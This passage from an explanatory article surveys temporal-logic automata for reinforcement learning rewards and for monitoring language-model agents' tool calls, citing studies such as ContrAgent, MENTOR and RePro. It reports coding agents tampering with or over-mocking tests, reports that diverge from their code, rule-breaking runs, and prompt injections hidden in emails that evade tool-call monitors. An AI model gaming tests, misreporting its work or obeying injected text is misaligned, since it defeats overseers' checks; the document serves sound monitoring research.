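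The threshold can be very late in theory. For five states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the worst-case bound puts it at stage 97, with a permitted error of about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. In practice it came much earlier. Across nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each, the policies' success rates settled at stage 2 in the median case. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to close only around stage 16, long after the learner had found a good policy. The program tested included practical changes to the algorithm, and on one of the benchmarks the best possible success probability is 0, so any policy would have passed.

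### What carries over to a trained neural network

All of these convergence results concern environments with finitely many states, which the learner can observe fully and record in a table or an explicit model. Palasamudram and colleagues leave methods that learn without such a model to future work. A neural network shares its parameters among all states, so an update that improves one estimate can make others worse. Training may converge to a poor policy or fail to converge. A correct translation from formula to reward therefore shows that the network was trained on the right objective, but not that the learned policy is close to optimal.

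If every episode ends, and the agent earns 1 at the end for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, its expected undiscounted return equals its probability of satisfying the formula. This holds for every policy, regardless of how training went. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves it for several agents with finite-trace formulas. The paper then fixes the final policies and uses new runs to estimate how often they satisfy the formulas, so the estimate doesn't depend on training having converged. It is also valid when the policy is a large neural network.

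A discounted return alone doesn't show how often an agent satisfies the formula. If the only reward is a single 1 for satisfying the formula, the expected discounted return can't exceed the satisfaction probability. With γ = 0.99, an expected return of 0.83 could come from an agent that always takes the detour, or from one that succeeds on its first move 83% of the time and otherwise fails. The evaluator can tell them apart by logging whether each run reached an accepting state. The bound doesn't apply to shaped rewards or to machines that give several rewards per run.

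The average-reward translation also gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability of any policy in a finite environment, including one computed by a neural network. But the bound depends on the average reward over an infinite run, so an evaluator can use the average from a 10,000-step test only with reason to think that the agent has already settled into its long-term behaviour.

Claims that a network is optimal, or within some distance of optimal, generally can't be justified. Suppose tests show that a trained agent delivers the coffee 90% of the time. It may take a risky step because discounting made that more rewarding than a detour, because training missed the detour, or because the building doesn't have one. The success rate would be the same in each case. If the evaluator has a model of the building, model checking can compute the highest achievable probability of success. Without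 one, the evaluator can retrain the agent with a higher discount factor and compare success rates on new runs. A clearly higher rate would show that the first policy wasn't the best available, but an unchanged rate would be inconclusive.

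## Do declared progress states work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent calls software tools to edit a file, run a command or look up an order, then reads the result and chooses the next call. The software can log every call with its arguments and result, so the log already contains many events that a robot would have to detect with a camera. This makes automata attractive for monitoring such agents.

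The grid-world experiments don't show whether automata also help language-model agents learn. CRM, for example, replays each step as if the reward machine had been in another state. A language model chooses its calls from a transcript of everything so far, so replaying a step this way would mean rewriting the transcript to match.

### "Run the tests before committing"

A programmer might tell a coding agent: "Run the tests before committing, and never edit the tests." To commit is to save a set of changes to the project's history. Programmers often put such instructions in a rules file, but *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) points out that a rules file is prose, which the agent may or may not act on. A program can check the instruction if it is written with four propositions:

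- *edit*: the call changes a file outside the test folder;
- *pass*: the call runs the tests and they all pass;
- *commit*: the call makes a commit;
- *tamper*: the call changes a file in the test folder.

With W for weak until, the obvious formula is

((¬commit) W pass) ∧ G ¬tamper.

This lets the agent run the tests once, rewrite the program and commit the untested result. In a stricter version, every edit cancels the earlier test run:

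((¬commit) W pass) ∧ G(edit → ((¬commit) W pass)) ∧ G ¬tamper

If each call makes at most one proposition true, progression turns this formula into an automaton with three states:

| State | edit | pass | commit | tamper | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | untested | tested | rejected | rejected | untested |
| Tested | untested | tested | tested | rejected | tested |
| Rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

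Here is a run that satisfies the first formula but violates the second:

| Call | Label | State after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Change the program | {edit} | untested |
| Run the tests; two fail | {} | untested |
| Change the program again | {edit} | untested |
| Run the tests; all pass | {pass} | tested |
| Tidy up the program | {edit} | untested |
| Commit | {commit} | rejected |

The English instruction fits both formulas, so someone has to decide which one it means. An agent that does nothing satisfies both formulas. Adding `F commit`, which requires the agent to commit eventually, rules this out and brings the stricter formula's automaton to five states.

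Unreliable tests can also fail after an earlier pass, with no edit in between, and the stricter formula ignores this. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) covers this case with a rule that lets an agent merge a change only if the tests have passed with no later visible failure. In the paper's example, several agents work in parallel and may see events in different orders. The testing agent may send a failure report before the merge, but the merging agent may not receive it until afterwards. A monitor that sorts events by sending time would block this merge, but the paper's logic would not, because it counts only what has reached the merging agent.

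### What a tool log can settle

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) lists tests that a monitor can compute from a log without using a model, including whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, and how many calls the agent has made. A monitor can compute all four propositions above this way if the agent has separate tools for editing, testing and committing.

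An agent that can run any command is harder to monitor. A script can change a test file without the file's name appearing in the command, so the monitor has to compare the test folder before and after each call. If a single command runs the tests and then edits the program, the monitor should move to "untested".

| Statement | Evidence in the log | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent committed | The command and its result | Very little |
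| The tests passed | The test program's exit code | Whether all the tests ran |
| The agent left the tests alone | The test folder before and after | Whether a setting elsewhere disabled a test |
| The bug is fixed | Passing tests, at most | Every case that the tests don't cover |

The last statement needs judgement, and the agent's own report doesn't settle it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) treats an agent's report of its changes as a claim rather than evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* uses a stronger check, a set of tests that the agent never sees, to look for gaps between what agents report and what their code does.

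"Never edit the tests" is easy to check but may be the wrong rule, because it would reject an agent for adding a test for a bug it has just fixed. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. A looser rule could protect old tests and allow new ones, but the new tests may be weak. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of other authors' commits. A test that uses a mock can pass even though the real component would fail.

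### Blocking and steering tool calls

Most of these studies use temporal rules as a shield. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a shield on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. If the model starts to write a call that breaks a rule, the software makes it generate a different call.

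With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Perfect conformance is expected because the software lets through only calls that satisfy the encoded rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because it shows that blocking calls didn't stop the agents from finishing their work. The guarantee holds only if no other process changes the tools' data during the checks.

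Xiao and colleagues compile LTLf formulas into a monitor called ContrAgent. They compared it with other safeguards on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks per domain and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
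| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The benchmark suits automata because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions that the researchers could compile directly, whereas a company's policy is usually written in prose.

A monitor of tool calls also misses harm done in words. In recorded attacks that hid instructions in an email or web page, ContrAgent's rules cut the success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks they missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only made the agent give the attacker's answer in its reply.

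*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from prose manuals, which a language model translates into LTL formulas and conditions on the arguments of the agent's calls. Software then works out, for each machine state, which calls would make compliance impossible and which would fulfil an outstanding duty. If an agent tries to book a trip without first checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the check. It also prevents the agent from finishing while the booking is outstanding, so the machine state guides the agent as well as restricting it.

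The researchers counted a task as reliable only if all five runs succeeded. These are the results for one agent, Gemma 4, in two of the test domains:

| Guard | Operations, 47 tasks | Retail, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 62% | 19% |
| Progent (model writes rules during the run) | 47% | 21% |
| DynaGuard (model judges each call) | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR, advice as text | 72% | 40% |
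| MENTOR, also changes the model's word probabilities | 57% | 25% |

The standard errors are 5 to 7 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated blocked calls when the guard gave no advice. Even with the best guard, Gemma 4 was reliable on fewer than half of the retail tasks.

MENTOR also depends on one language model to translate the manual into formulas, with no guarantee that they match it, and on another to sort free-text tool results into labels. An auditor can replay the automaton exactly but has to check those labels separately.

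In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model writes the rules. It reads finished runs and proposes formulas such as "an agent that has a wooden pickaxe doesn't craft another one". On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. The rule-writing model worked only on failed tasks, for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, but each average comes from at most five runs.

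The software also drops a rule if the agent runs into it too often, so an evaluator needs a record of which rules applied at each step. Since nobody declared the rules, obeying them is not evidence that the agent did what a person wanted.

### Scoring runs and training on the score

A monitor that blocks tool calls can also score finished runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 customer-service runs against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never completed a task all four times without breaking a rule. Much of this is due to one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude's successful runs broke it. A company may care much less about this violation than about an unapproved refund, so an evaluator needs the results for each rule as well as the total.

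Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use such a score as a training reward. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 300 examples and tested on 360 synthetic tasks that required calling arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. Correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, the average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two task patterns that were missing from the training data, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%.

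This is weak evidence that temporal rules help language models learn. Compliance with the rules made up only half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference run, so the rules alone may not explain the gain. The researchers also derived the rules from reference runs, which most real tasks lack. The model received a score for each finished run and had no machine state to act on, so the experiment doesn't test the main idea of the product MDP. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used foundation models to write reward machines, but the agents trained on those machines were mostly game characters and robot arms, so their work doesn't provide the missing evidence either.

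A model that follows the procedure more closely can also get fewer answers right. Before any training or blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 on compliance but answered only 43.3% correctly. When Elkoussy and Perez used the rules to block calls with a warning, compliance improved for five of seven models and fell slightly for two that already scored highly.

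Researchers disagree about whether to reward intermediate steps. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise, arguing that elaborate rewards for tool use can discourage exploration and that agents can exploit them. *CM2* (2026) instead trains on checklists of yes-or-no criteria, which a language model judges. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks by 8 to 12 points. Readers can inspect a checklist's criteria, as they can an automaton's, but whether each criterion counts as met depends on the language model's judgment.

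It is also unclear whether a language model learns to track a machine's state by itself when rewards depend on that state. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this by hiding an automaton behind text-based tools. Before reward training, the model already represented part of the state over short runs, and the training neither added to this nor removed it. This is a weak reason to keep the record outside the model, since the experiment was only a feasibility test.

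### Progress that a model estimates

Some progress leaves no clear event in the log. An agent that has narrowed a bug down to one of three files is closer to fixing it, but its tool calls may look the same as those of an agent that has made no progress.

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, have the model rate its own progress. Their method, RePro, asks for a percentage at each step. After the run, the model sees the whole transcript and the outcome, and rates every step again. If p(t) is the later rating for step t, the step earns an extra reward of

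β · (p(t+1) − p(t)),

where β sets the size of the bonus. Smaller rewards encourage the first ratings to agree with the later ones.

On a simulated shopping site, RePro raised the average success rates of three small models by 6 to 12 points over training that only asked for progress estimates. Some of that gain came from warm-up examples annotated by another model. RePro's best success rates were 5 to 7 points higher than those of models given the same warm-up but ordinary reinforcement learning. This gap is a better estimate of what the self-ratings add.

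Asking a model to rate its progress without training it to do so can lower its success rate. GPT-5.1's fell from 42.8% to 36.3% when it had to assess its progress before each action. In one pilot run, a model rated the task 80% complete because it treated an available colour as already selected. An automaton with a proposition for clicking on the colour would not have recorded it as selected.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that progress on these tasks has no ground truth, so they can't measure how accurate the ratings are. They show instead that the later ratings separate successful runs from failed ones. The gap is 32 points for the middle-sized model, compared with 1 point for the baseline's ratings. But the model already knows the outcome when it gives the later ratings, so hindsight alone could produce this gap.

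The bonus resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't have its guarantee. Without discounting, the bonuses in a run add up to β times the change from the first rating to the last. The ratings depend on how the run ended and on the model being trained, so two runs through the same situations can receive different totals.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use a language model only to write the progress measure. In their method, PRM4RL, GPT-4o writes one Python function that identifies the current subtask and another that computes overall progress. The second function serves as the shaping potential, so the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping applies, under the same conditions. On two hard simulated robot tasks, PRM4RL succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. These agents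 were robot controllers, so the results provide little evidence about agents that call tools.

PRM4RL's functions read only the current state, which would be a problem for the test-and-commit rule because the program's files can look the same whether or not the tests have run since the last edit. The automaton has two working states to record this difference.

Learned estimates can also fail abruptly. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, reward a robot whenever a vision-language model's progress estimate reaches a new high. If the estimate jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 because the model mistakes another object for the target, real progress earns no reward until the estimate passes 0.9. They filter out isolated peaks for this reason.

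| Record of progress | What an evaluator can recompute | What it covers that an automaton on exact log entries can't | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton on exact log entries | Every state, from the log and the formula | – | The rule leaves something out, or the agent satisfies it without doing the job |
| Automaton with a model's labels | Every state, once the labels are fixed | Events reported in free text | The model mislabels a result |
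| Checklist with a model as judge | The total, from the judge's logged answers | Qualities such as whether a reply is helpful | The judge errs, or the agent learns to please it |
| RePro's ratings | The bonuses, from the logged ratings | Gradual progress without clear stages | The model is overconfident, or hindsight colours its ratings |
| PRM4RL's functions | Every value, from the code and logged states | Degrees of progress within a stage | The code measures the wrong thing or needs a forgotten event |

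An evaluator can combine these records. For a bug-fixing agent, the automaton can track edits, tests and commits, while a person or a second model judges whether the bug is fixed. Logging that judgement separately, along with who made it, lets a later reader dispute it without questioning the rest of the record. The evaluator can also check self-ratings against the automaton on tasks where the log is enough to determine the stage. If a model rates its work 95% complete while the automaton is still in "untested", at least that rating is suspect.
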